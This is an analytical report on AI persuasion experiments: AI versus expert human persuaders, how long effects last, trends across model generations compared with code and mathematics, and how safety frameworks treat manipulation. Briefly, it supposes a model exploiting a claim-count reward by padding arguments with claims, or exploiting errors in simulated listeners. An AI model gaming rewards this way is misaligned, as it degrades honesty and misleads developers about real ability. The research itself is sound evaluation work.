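To show that these gains transfer, researchers would have to train a persuader against simulated listeners, then compare it with its untrained version on people, using the usual control group and 0–100 scale. They should also test a version from midway through training, because if the persuader were exploiting an error in the simulation, its simulated score would keep rising after its effect on people stopped growing. Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 900 listeners per version, so comparing three versions would cost around £7,500 in listeners' pay. By the earlier estimate, a 2-point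 gain would equal the gain from nearly two years of growth in computation. If further training kept increasing the effect on people without new human data, persuasion would belong much closer to code than the theory placed it.

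## Experiments that pit AI against expert human persuaders

In a 2026 study of 18,978 conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded every kind of human expert they recruited. This is the hardest result so far to reconcile with the view that AI is held back in skills that are hard to check. Listeners' reactions are a poor training signal, so on that view one might expect AI to still be a mediocre persuader.

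### Four contests

The study consists of four experiments, run from October 2025 to May 2026 with 6,923 listeners. In the first three, each listener had a typed conversation about one of ten British policy proposals with either an AI or a human, and the researchers didn't tell them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The AI persuaders were leading commercial models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers instructed them to rely on information, the approach that had worked best in the 2025 conversation project.

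| Human persuaders | Background | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 132 people from an online recruitment site | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 people who came through a four-round online persuasion contest | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 debaters of world-championship standard | 4.6 |
| Canvassers | 19 professionals with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 5.9 |

The experts had time to prepare and good reason to try hard. The debaters researched their issues in advance, held about five practice conversations each and competed for bonuses of £1,000. The canvassers received the issues a week ahead and earned £140 an hour. The 4.6-point lead comes from comparing the debaters with the AI's average across three experiments. In the debaters' own experiment, the lead was 6.0 points.

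The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Each listener received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave donated more.

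A separate American study also found AI more persuasive than human campaigners, though the comparison was less even. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested conversations with four models against a campaign video about letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition. The conversations raised support by 20.3 percentage points and the video by 13.5. But the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds and the conversations typically lasted seven turns, so some of the difference may come from the extra time and attention.

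### Slowing the AI down

In the expert study, the AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. Over a typical conversation of six turns, the AI wrote nearly 1,800 words and a debater about 320.

To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues tested a version of the AI limited to human speed and length. Delaying the replies was easy, but the models didn't keep reliably to a word limit. The researchers therefore reset the limit every day, using the formula

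next limit = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

where E is the debaters' average message length, M is the AI's average so far and p is the share of the planned conversations already complete. Suppose E is 51 words and the AI has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of conversations. The next limit is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words, which would bring the final average back to 51. In practice the limited AI finished with an average of 55 words and a delay of 92 seconds.

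The AI limited to human speed and length was 4.2 points less persuasive than the normal AI. Coached debaters in the same experiment were 4.1 points less persuasive than the normal AI, so they and the limited AI effectively tied. Most of the AI's lead over the best human persuaders therefore seems to come from how much it can write in the time available.

The test changed speed and length together, so it can't separate their effects. A 92-second wait may irritate a listener regardless of what the reply says. Listeners rated the limited AI's arguments about 12 points weaker and said they learned about 12 points less, but their ratings for enjoying the conversation and feeling understood were also 6 to 7 points lower.

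### Claim count as an explanation

According to Hackenburg and colleagues, the extra text helps because it contains more statements that someone could check, whether or not they are true. The normal AI made about 37 such claims per conversation and the limited AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the average claim count accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The relationship was equally strong among the human groups alone and among the AI groups alone. In an analysis that included both claim count and word count, claim count was more strongly associated with persuasion.

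In the 2025 conversation project, Hackenburg and colleagues had already estimated that the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all their experimental conditions, and 75% among models with their developers' own post-training. They predicted that AI could overtake elite human persuaders because it can produce so much information so quickly.

But a correlation across conditions doesn't prove that the claims cause the persuasion. The 13 groups also differ in knowledge, motivation and writing skill, and a persuader who knows a subject well will probably make more claims and choose better arguments. Averaging hides most of the variation between conversations, so the fit looks tighter than it would across individual listeners. Even in the 2025 project, where the researchers randomly assigned instructions, telling a model to use facts could change its tone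 and structure as well as the number of claims it makes.

Claim count alone doesn't easily explain how well the coached debaters did. Coaching raised their claims per conversation by 1.6, or 54%, which implies an increase from about 3 to about 4.6. Suppose that slowing the AI made it less persuasive only by cutting its claims from 37 to 12. Each halving of the claim count would then reduce persuasion by about 2.6 points, and the debaters, with 4.6 claims, should have trailed the slowed AI by about 3.6 points, but they tied. Either the debaters got more out of each claim, or slowing the AI also made it less persuasive in other ways. Across the first two experiments, humans were also an estimated 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at the same claim count, although this difference could be due to chance (95% interval −0.1 to 3.0).

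Chen and colleagues found that instructing a model to use information doesn't always make it more persuasive. They gave four models the same information instruction as the conversation project and compared it with a plain request to persuade. The information instruction did better with three of the models, by about one or two percentage points. It did worse with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, raising support for the chatbot's position by 12.7 points, compared with 17.1 for the plain request. If GPT-4.1 made more claims under the information instruction, as models did in the conversation project, then it persuaded people less while making more claims.

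Even if claims do cause persuasion, they could do so in several ways. Each claim might add a little, a long list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular listener, or listeners might take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. To isolate the effect of claims, researchers could have one model write messages of equal length and randomly vary how many checkable claims they contain. If persuasion didn't change, the claim count would just be a marker for something else.

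Accuracy seems to matter little. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims (R² of 0.75 against 0.89), and listeners' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims (r = 0.05). A reward based on listeners' ratings would therefore do little to discourage false claims.

### Why human experts may be a low bar

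People learning to be more persuasive get poor feedback, as a model in training does. A debater may never find out whether a listener changed her mind. Even if the listener says she did, one person's reaction is weak evidence of whether the argument was good.

The debaters in the expert study each held about 18 conversations in their first experiment. Suppose a debater had tried two styles of argument nine times each, and one style was really 2 points better. If individual attitudes vary by 20 points, as assumed earlier, the better style would have come out ahead only 58% of the time. The debaters couldn't have made this comparison anyway, because they received no feedback on their persuasiveness until the second experiment.

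Hackenburg and colleagues gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their own results and see what the AI would have said at key moments. Coaching improved their persuasive effect by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. With just over 1,000 conversations before coaching and a similar number after, the margin of error is at least 1.3 points either way, so coaching could have added 2 points or nothing.

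Individual persuaders also differed very little. The researchers estimated that true persuasive effects had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points within each class of human persuader, except for debaters, where the estimate was zero and they cautiously used 0.7 instead. At 0.7 points, AI's 4.6-point lead is more than six standard deviations, and no human persuader in the first two experiments appears to have matched the AI's average. If practice produced great persuaders as it produces chess grandmasters, a few people should stand far above the rest.

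In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009) concluded that skilled intuition needs reliable cues, prolonged practice, and quick, clear feedback. Chess masters and livestock judges have all three, but stockbrokers and people who select job candidates mostly don't, and their judgements tend to be poor even after long experience. Kahneman and Klein weren't writing about persuasion, but choosing the next argument in a conversation also requires judging how the listener will react.

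People can become skilled at a task even when its results are noisy. Kahneman and Klein count poker as an example, although luck decides many hands. But a poker player sees the result of each hand within minutes and may play many thousands of them. Debaters mostly learn from judges, who give quick, clear verdicts on which side argued better, but pleasing a judge is a different skill from changing the mind of someone who disagrees.

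Canvassers are a harder case, because every conversation ends with a donation or a refusal. Suppose one opening line persuades 10% of people to donate and another persuades 11%. A canvasser who used each line 5,000 times and kept a tally would identify the better one about 95% of the time. Each conversation provides little information, but 10,000 of them provide enough to learn from.

But people are bad at extracting this kind of information. Kahneman and Klein explain that when cues are weak, statistical methods are more likely than people to find them, and use them consistently. They cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared professionals' judgements with mechanical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the professionals in 8, with no difference in the other 65. Canvassers also learn mainly by speaking, so some of their skill may not carry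 over to typing.

Still, people do learn something about persuasion. The debaters were 3.6 points more persuasive than ordinary laypeople. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 people predicted how well seven messages would encourage Americans to wear masks. Academics and professionals in behavioural science predicted more accurately than laypeople, but all the groups overestimated the messages' effects, as one would expect of people who rarely see measured results.

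The slowed-down AI and the human persuaders tied when they wrote at the same speed and length. Poor feedback could have held both back, but 55-word messages could also have left little room for anyone to be brilliant, so the tie is a reason for caution about the feedback explanation. Researchers could test the two explanations by giving persuaders accurate feedback from thousands of listeners and seeing whether they improved without writing more.

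### From a lead to a rate of improvement

Beating human experts is therefore weak evidence of how fast AI persuasion is improving, because those experts may be easy to beat. This is an inference, since the contests weren't designed to measure a rate. Programmers can run their code and see within seconds whether it works, so the best of them have had years of good feedback. Persuaders mostly couldn't learn from their mistakes this way. AI could therefore overtake expert persuaders before expert programmers, even if its persuasion were improving more slowly than its code.

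The abilities behind AI's lead, writing quickly and recalling facts, are general ones that it could have acquired without any training on listeners' reactions. They also can't keep producing gains at the same rate. Replies that arrive in under a second can't get noticeably faster, and at a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, listeners already need about seven minutes to read what the AI writes in a 14-minute conversation. Further gains would have to come from choosing better arguments, the part of persuasion that is hard to check.

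### Text, strangers and small sums

The format of these contests favored AI. Everyone had to type, and the human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or start writing while they waited for a reply. The researchers disabled pasting to prevent people from using AI-generated answers, but real campaigners can send prepared text. If speed and volume explain most of AI's lead, the lead should shrink when human persuaders can paste, and also in spoken conversation, where the pace of speech limits both sides. The researchers tested neither prediction in these experiments.

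The listeners were paid volunteers talking with strangers. Outside a survey, many people would ignore a long political message or leave the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues had raised the same doubt in 2025, writing that people may be least willing to take part in the long, fact-filled conversations that persuade best. Human persuaders may also do better with people who know and trust them, such as friends or patients. The study didn't include experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians.

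The donation result shows that AI's advantage isn't confined to what people say in surveys, because giving away part of a £1 bonus is a real decision. But the sum was small, and it is unknown whether the advantage would hold for a monthly donation or a vote.

### How long the effects last

Prediction 5 was that AI would improve more at changing immediate attitudes than at changing lasting beliefs. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the listeners, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their attitudes again, five to ten months after their conversations. The table gives the effects for these people, with 95% intervals for the follow-up.

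| | Just after the conversation | Five to ten months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9) |
| AI's lead | 5.6 points | 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4) |

About 14% of the AI's effect remained. In the donation experiment, listeners received another £1 after four and a half months and decided again how much to give. By then, the AI's effect was no longer detectable. The researchers hadn't registered this follow-up in advance, but listeners who had talked with an AI were about as likely to return as those who had talked with a person.

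In the 2025 project, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If the effect kept shrinking at that rate, about 1% would remain after five months. The 14% in the later study suggests that most of the shift disappears early and a small part lasts much longer, although the two studies used different models and issues.

The part of the effect that lasted is evidence that at least some listeners changed their minds, since politeness towards a chatbot shouldn't affect a rating given ten months later. Some of the 11 points that disappeared may have been real changes of mind that faded, and some may have been politeness from the start.

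The follow-up partly supports prediction 5. AI's lead over people was almost four times as large just after the conversation as months later, so an immediate rating greatly overstates the lasting advantage. Prediction 5 also included the possibility that gains in immediate persuasion would make the effect less durable. The follow-up shows no sign of this, since the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did. The researchers had reason to expect such a trade-off, because long, rapid messages leave listeners less time to think of objections, and attitudes formed with less thought tend to fade sooner. A proper test would follow up listeners who had talked with the same model either before or after it was trained on immediate ratings.

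Such a test would be expensive. Suppose training adds 2 points to a model's immediate effect and 14% of that gain, or 0.28 points, survives. Detecting 2 points takes about 900 listeners for each version of the model. Detecting 0.28 points takes about 45,000, and all of them would have to come back months later. A developer who wanted to train on lasting beliefs would also need about 50 times as many listeners, and would have to wait most of a year for each round of scores.

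## Persuasion scores across model generations, beside code and mathematics

AI's current lead over human experts in persuasion doesn't show how fast AI improved. To measure that, researchers would have to test old and new models on the same issues, with the same instructions and the same kind of listener, which they have rarely done.

### Early comparisons

Anthropic made one of the first attempts in April 2024, in the study by Durmus and colleagues mentioned earlier. People rated how much they agreed with a claim before and after reading a short argument for it. Among both the smaller and the larger Claude models, each generation moved ratings further than the last, and the newest, Claude 3 Opus, was about as persuasive as human writers.

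OpenAI tested how persuasive its models were using ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Human judges rated replies by models and by forum users, and a model's percentile was the chance that its reply was rated more persuasive than a randomly chosen human one. In its system cards from late 2024, OpenAI placed its leading models at roughly the 80th to 90th percentile, which left little room for later models to show progress. The judges also rated how persuasive a reply seemed, not whether it changed anyone's mind. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its safety framework.

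Pooling studies hasn't revealed a trend either. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) grouped twelve results by model family and found no significant differences between the families. The GPT-4 family scored 0.06 standard deviations higher than GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.25. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the top of that interval is a gain of 5 points, so the results are compatible with either no progress or a lot of it.

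### The nearest thing to a series

The best dated figures come from the 2025 conversation project, which tested several of OpenAI's models in the same way. The last row of the table comes from the expert study and gives the average for the leading models in its first two experiments.

| Model | Release | Instructions and issues | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About two years before GPT-4.5 | Eight strategies, 697 issues | 8.4 |
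| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Same | 8.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Same | 11.4 and 10.5 (two studies) |
| GPT-4o | March 2025 | Same | 11.8 |
| Leading models, pooled | Tested from October 2025 | Facts and evidence only, ten issues | 13.9 |

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o scored 3.1 points higher than the August 2024 version, released less than eight months earlier, which is a gain of 4.9 points a year. But this rate comes from a single pair of models, and starting from an older model gives a much lower one. GPT-3.5, which is much older, was almost as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. From GPT-3.5 to the March 2025 GPT-4o, the gain was about 3.3 points in a little over two years, or roughly 1.6 points a year, not far above the 1.1 points implied by growth in computation.

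Nearly all of that gain came at the end. This resembles the progress in steps described in prediction 4, but we don't know what OpenAI changed in GPT-4o, so we can't tell whether new data on listeners' responses caused the step.

The additional 2 points in the last row should not be read as progress, because much of the test changed. In the expert study, Hackenburg and colleagues let the elite debaters choose the policy positions they expected to argue most persuasively, and used those positions for everyone. The earlier 2025 project used a broad sample of issues that were not chosen for being easy to argue. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes in the expert study, compared with an average of nine in the earlier project. The expert study's control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, whereas the earlier project defined its control group only as people who had no persuasive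 conversation.

The instructions alone could explain most of the difference. In the 2025 project, telling models to use facts and evidence produced an average effect of 10.6 points, about 13% more than the average of 9.4 across all conditions. Adding 13% to the 11.8 points of the March 2025 GPT-4o gives 13.3, close to the 13.9 in the expert study. This rough adjustment is probably too small for that model, which responded unusually strongly to the instruction.

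The expert study's AI persuaders also included older models, with ChatGPT-4o tested alongside GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.1 alongside Claude Opus 4.6. These pairs did the same task, so they are a better guide to progress than the pooled average. Hackenburg and colleagues describe Opus 4.6 as consistently the best performer, which suggests some improvement on Opus 4.1. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 462* that both Claude models were ahead of GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 in the study's first version. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, but the ranking agrees with the researchers' description. In that ranking, Opus 4.1 was more persuasive than newer models from two other companies, so which company made a model can matter more than when it was released.

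### Two generations linked by one model

Chen and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison of generations. In August 2025, they tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 on two American issues, the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. In November, they used the same issues to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 again.

The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because in November the chatbots argued only against what each listener already believed. Grok 4 took part in both rounds, so it can serve as a link between them. The table shows how far the average effect of the other three models exceeded Grok 4's. It uses only the positions that chatbots argued in both rounds, for higher tuition support and against a higher minimum wage.

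| Issue and measure | Older models, August | Newer models, November |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage, five-point rating | 17% | 20% |
| Tuition, five-point rating | 15% | 39% |
| Minimum wage, share on the chatbot's side | 9% | 42% |
| Tuition, share on the chatbot's side | 10% | 38% |

The newer models have a larger lead over Grok 4 in every row. Dividing November's ratio by August's gives an improvement of 2% to 30%. The August effects were about 14 points on a 0–100 scale, so the improvement could be from 0.3 to about 4 points.

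The smallest estimate may be the most reliable. On tuition, the August listeners were divided, while the November listeners all started out opposed, and some models may be especially good at persuading opponents. On the minimum wage, most listeners began as supporters both times, so the audiences were more alike. The 42% figure for that issue is weak evidence about the newer models, because their average was only slightly higher than the older models' (14.5 percentage points, compared with 13.9), while Grok 4's score fell from 12.7 to 10.2. That fall could be due to chance or to a change xAI made to the model.

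Persuasion can appear to improve rapidly or decline slightly depending on the instructions in the prompt. When the researchers asked only for persuasion, the lead of OpenAI's model over Grok 4 grew from 26% to 57%, averaged over the two issues. When they also told the models to use information, OpenAI's model went from level with Grok 4 to 9% behind.

Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their results are consistent with that, but the researchers didn't set out to isolate the effect of ability, and a gain that depends this much on the prompt is weak evidence of a general trend.

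### Code and mathematics over the same years

For software, the most useful long series comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do without help. METR measures how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

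These figures need some correction. METR lowered its values for recent models by up to 20% in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026). The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time doubles every 4.2 months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, a level the best models had reached by then.

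Persuasive effect grew by 36% between the two versions of GPT-4o. In the same time, task length would have grown almost fourfold if it had doubled every four months.

Scores in mathematics rose even faster. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult problems. In *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the technology outlet QbitAI reported that the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%. Epoch AI corrected the problems in June 2026 and reduced their number from 50 to 43, so the two scores come from different versions of the test, but a correction of that size couldn't account for most of the rise.

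### Why the rates can't be divided

A percentage growth rate is informative only if the scale has a meaningful zero and room to grow. Without both, the 17-month doubling time for persuasion implied by the two versions of GPT-4o doesn't show that software ability improves about four times as fast.

Comparing the percentage increase in persuasion scores with the increase in Epoch AI's index of general ability is meaningless, because the index has no natural zero. The best score on the index rose 10%, from 136.6 in September 2024 to 150.0 in August 2025, which would suggest that persuasion improved much faster than general ability. But subtracting 100 from every score on the index would turn that 10% into 37% without changing the order of the models.

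Attitude scales have a meaningful zero, since a persuader can have no effect, but they also have a ceiling. In the earlier example, the average listener started at 41 and could rise by at most 59 points. If the effect of the March 2025 GPT-4o had doubled every four months, it would have reached 94 points within a year. Even a perfect persuader's effect could not match the growth in METR's series for long, so the faster growth of task length is not evidence for the verification rule.

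Measuring task length avoids a ceiling because METR can always add longer tasks. If it had used only one-hour tasks, success rates would have risen from near zero to near 100% and stopped there, even as the models kept improving. Persuasion experiments have the same limitation as that fixed set of tasks, because they measure how far an ordinary volunteer's opinion shifts and have no equivalent of longer tasks, such as listeners more committed to the opposing view.

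Whether the 3.1-point gain from one update to GPT-4o is large also depends on the comparison. It is small next to the differences between listeners. With the 15-point standard deviation used earlier, a randomly chosen listener who had talked with the newer version would end up with a higher rating than one who had talked with the older version only 56% of the time. But the gain is large next to the differences between human persuaders. The gap between laypeople and elite debaters in the expert study was 3.6 points, though that figure comes from a different experiment.

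Progress in persuasion can look slow or fast depending on how it is measured. The fairest way to compare it with progress in code might be to measure each against the differences between people, but nobody seems to have measured the differences between programmers and the gains from each model generation on the same scale.

### Converting opponents as a common measure

It is fairer to express persuasion as a success rate, like a benchmark score. The natural choice is the share of people who start out opposing a position and end up supporting it. In the expert study, AI converted 48% of initial opponents, while the groups of human persuaders converted between 24% and 34%. AI's average lead was 16.5 percentage points, which puts the human average at 31.5%.

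Success rates still have a ceiling, and going from 95% to 98% may take as much skill as going from 50% to 70%. Statisticians often deal with this by using log-odds, which stretch the scale near 0% and 100%:

change = ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂)) − ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁))

where p₁ and p₂ are the earlier and later success rates. From 31.5% to 48%, the change is 0.70.

To turn this into a rate, we need a date when AI and human persuaders were equally persuasive. In the spring 2024 study of single messages, no model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers. If AI would also have matched people in conversation at that time, it gained 0.70 in a little under two years, or about 0.4 a year. The table compares this rate with the benchmarks. The figures for SWE-bench Verified and the easier FrontierMath tiers come from Chen and colleagues, who took them from Epoch AI.

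| Measure | Period | Success rate | Change in log-odds per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 to September 2026 | 5% to 97.6% | 5.7 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | June 2024 to December 2025 | 1% to 41% | 2.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | June 2024 to December 2025 | 32% to 65% | 0.9 |
| Initial opponents converted | Spring 2024 to early 2026 | 31.5% (assumed) to 48% | 0.4 |

The figure for persuasion is probably too high. The models of 2024 could already write much faster than people in conversation, so they may have been ahead already and gained less since. The code figure could be wrong in either direction. Faulty tests lower scores, as described earlier, but leading models had also seen some of the problems in training, which can raise their scores, according to an OpenAI audit reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has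 been competing on*.

The order of the gaps means much more than their size, because log-odds also depend on how varied the tasks are. If all the problems on a test are about equally hard, a small gain in ability can take a model from solving few of them to solving most. Listeners vary more. Some will agree with almost any reasonable argument and others will never change their minds, so the same gain in ability would persuade fewer additional people. The table therefore doesn't show that AI is improving 14 times as fast at mathematics as at persuasion.

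A human baseline can also be unstable. When a technical fault ruined the human video about the minimum wage, Chen and colleagues borrowed a result from their earlier study, in which a similar video had moved opinion by 9.7 percentage points. After they adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants, the figure fell to 5.9. The chatbots moved opinion by 13.6 points, which is 1.4 times the unadjusted figure and 2.3 times the adjusted one.

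### How far the data settle the order

AI has almost certainly improved faster at mathematics than at persuasion. Tier 4 went from almost unsolved to almost complete in 14 months. Persuasion scores show no comparable rise, even though AI still has room to improve, as it fails to convert about half of its opponents. AI has probably improved faster at code too, but the evidence is weaker because it relies on one flawed benchmark, METR's series, which has no ceiling, and an assumption about how persuasive AI was in 2024.

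The verification rule predicts this order, but the data can't show that ease of checking is the reason for it. The data also leave out long-term advice, which has no scores to compare, and end too early to show whether persuasion improved faster in 2026, when mathematics scores rose most.

A better series would be fairly cheap. Researchers could choose one open model as a reference, since nobody can withdraw or alter their copy of it, and test it every year beside the newest commercial models. Each round would use the same issues and both kinds of prompt, and recruit only people who start out opposed. To have an 80% chance of telling a 30% conversion rate from a 35% one, researchers would need about 1,400 listeners for each model and prompt. At £2.80 a conversation, each combination of model and prompt would cost roughly £3,900.

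## Competing explanations and the results that would overturn the forecast

Persuasion scores have risen more slowly than mathematics scores, as the verification rule predicts, but other explanations could also account for this. People may be hard to persuade, however good the persuader is. Persuasion may improve only as a by-product of general skill, or developers may not have tried to train it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, instead expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion early. These accounts predict different results if feedback on persuasion improves, so experiments can distinguish between them.

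### A limit on how far people move

Hackenburg and colleagues point to influential theories of communication that posit hard psychological limits on persuasion, and say such limits may stop AI from improving much further. The economist Tyler Cowen made this case informally in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), saying that as a professor he finds people "pretty hard to persuade". If a limit explains the slow progress, all competent persuaders should reach about the same level, and better feedback shouldn't raise that level.

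In the expert study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI moved listeners by 13.9 points, more than any group of people did on the same issues. Random laypeople moved them by 4.7 points, canvassers by 6.9, tournament winners by 7.2 and elite debaters by 8.3. After coaching, the debaters averaged 9.7, and the best individual among them reached an estimated 9.9. The apparent limit of about 10 points in the human results therefore reflects what people can do while typing, and the most that listeners can be moved may be higher than 13.9.

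Measured persuasion could also plateau because attitude ratings have a maximum, even if there is no psychological limit on how far people can be persuaded. AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among listeners at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points at the 75th, perhaps because people who already agree have less room to move. If so, the average over all listeners could level off while AI was still moving opponents further each year.

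The case for a limit on persuasion is stronger for lasting beliefs. Five to ten months after the conversations, only 1.9 points of AI's effect remained. There may be much more room to change what people say right after a conversation than what they think a year later, where there may be very little.

### Persuasion as a by-product of general skill

If AI beat the experts through general abilities, persuasion may improve whenever those abilities do, however anyone uses data from listeners. When Hackenburg and colleagues excluded the AI they had slowed down and adjusted for the number of claims, human persuaders were only 0.9 points behind AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% interval from 3.0 points behind to 1.1 ahead).

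The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had much greater general skill than GPT-3.5, yet the two were almost equally persuasive. The reward model also poses a difficulty for this account, because extra claims explain only a small part of the persuasiveness it added to the Llama models. That gain could still be partly transfer if GPT-4o could already recognise a good argument.

Transfer and the verification rule also overlap more than they seem to. Counting claims is easy to automate. GPT-4o's counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. A developer could therefore reward a model for making claims without paying listeners. That might improve persuasion quickly for a while, but the model could easily exploit the reward by padding its arguments with extra claims. In the expert study, AI was already making a claim about every 23 seconds.

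### Developers who haven't tried

Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, revised his view that verifiability is the best predictor of what AI will learn. He now thinks it takes "some combination of 'verifiable' plus 'labs care'". His example is chess. Some people took the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as a sign of general progress, but he says OpenAI had added a large amount of chess data to the training text. The summary gives a rough formula:

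capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

The formula is best treated as a sketch, because a language model wrote the summary from Karpathy's talk and earlier posts, though he read it before posting it. It still shows why slow progress is hard to interpret. Suppose we score each factor from 0 to 1 and hold the last two equal. A verifiability of 0.1 and training attention of 0.9 multiply to 0.09, and so do the same two numbers swapped. Slow progress in persuasion could therefore come from low verifiability or from little training attention.

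The factors also depend on each other. Developers pay more attention to skills that are easy to score, and economic value is one of the main reasons they pay attention to a skill, so the formula partly counts that value twice. Karpathy adds that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, and suggests using a council of language models to judge writing.

Meta's training on advertising clicks shows that commercial persuasion is worth money. But a company that sells a trusted assistant also has a reason not to train it to persuade, however easy the feedback is to collect. In Conversations with Tyler, Altman said that taking payment to rank a worse hotel above a better one would probably be "catastrophic" for ChatGPT's relationship with its users, though he expected OpenAI to try some kind of advertising.

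If AI persuasion is held back mainly because developers choose not to train for it, it should improve sharply as soon as a large developer decides to do so. The reward model's small gain on leading models doesn't rule this out, because its training data would have cost very little by the standards of a large AI company.

### Persuasion in safety frameworks

Developers' safety frameworks list the dangerous abilities they test for, which gives some evidence of how much attention persuasion gets. In December 2023, OpenAI named persuasion as one of four risks to track, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. Its highest risk level for persuasion, "critical", meant that a model could create content that would convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their interests.

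In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* limited the risks OpenAI tracks to those that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit these criteria. It also left persuasion off a separate list of risks that need more research before it can track them. Instead, OpenAI would rely on its Model Spec (a public document on how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

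An anonymous AI safety researcher told Fortune (2025) that terms of service could reasonably deal with malicious persuasion. He said the risk is hard to evaluate before release and more "amorphous" than the risk of AI helping someone carry out a chemical attack. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed with the removal in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepted that many problems of persuasion need a response from society, but argued that OpenAI should still track the ability itself.

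In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a warning level for harmful manipulation. It covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as the expected result. The company said the new level applied its research on how generative AI manipulates people. Within five months, the two companies had reached opposite decisions about whether to group this risk with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

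By May 2026, OpenAI had brought persuasion back in a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In August, the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that had dropped persuasion, though in response to its models' hacking abilities. In October, CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that OpenAI had reorganised its Model Spec around five values. One is human agency, which includes helping users make their own decisions.

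None of this shows whether developers train for persuasion, because a company's decision to track an ability is separate from its decision to train it. The new Model Spec also complicates the forecast. OpenAI says it is looking for training methods that help models absorb these values, and a model that learns to respect people's own decisions might score lower on persuasion than its predecessor. That drop would result from OpenAI's choice about how to train the model, so it would not be evidence of how hard persuasion is to check.

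### Altman's forecast

In an October 2023 post reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, Altman wrote that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". Three years later, AI is superhuman at persuasion in typed conversations between strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate a less than 0.1% chance that a new human persuader like those in their first two experiments would beat AI in this setting. Whether this came "well before" superhuman general intelligence is hard to judge until people agree on what that is and when AI reached it.

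Persuading better than people do is a much lower standard than OpenAI's old "critical" level, which meant being able to persuade almost anyone. AI was still far from that level in the expert study, where it won over about half of initial opponents.

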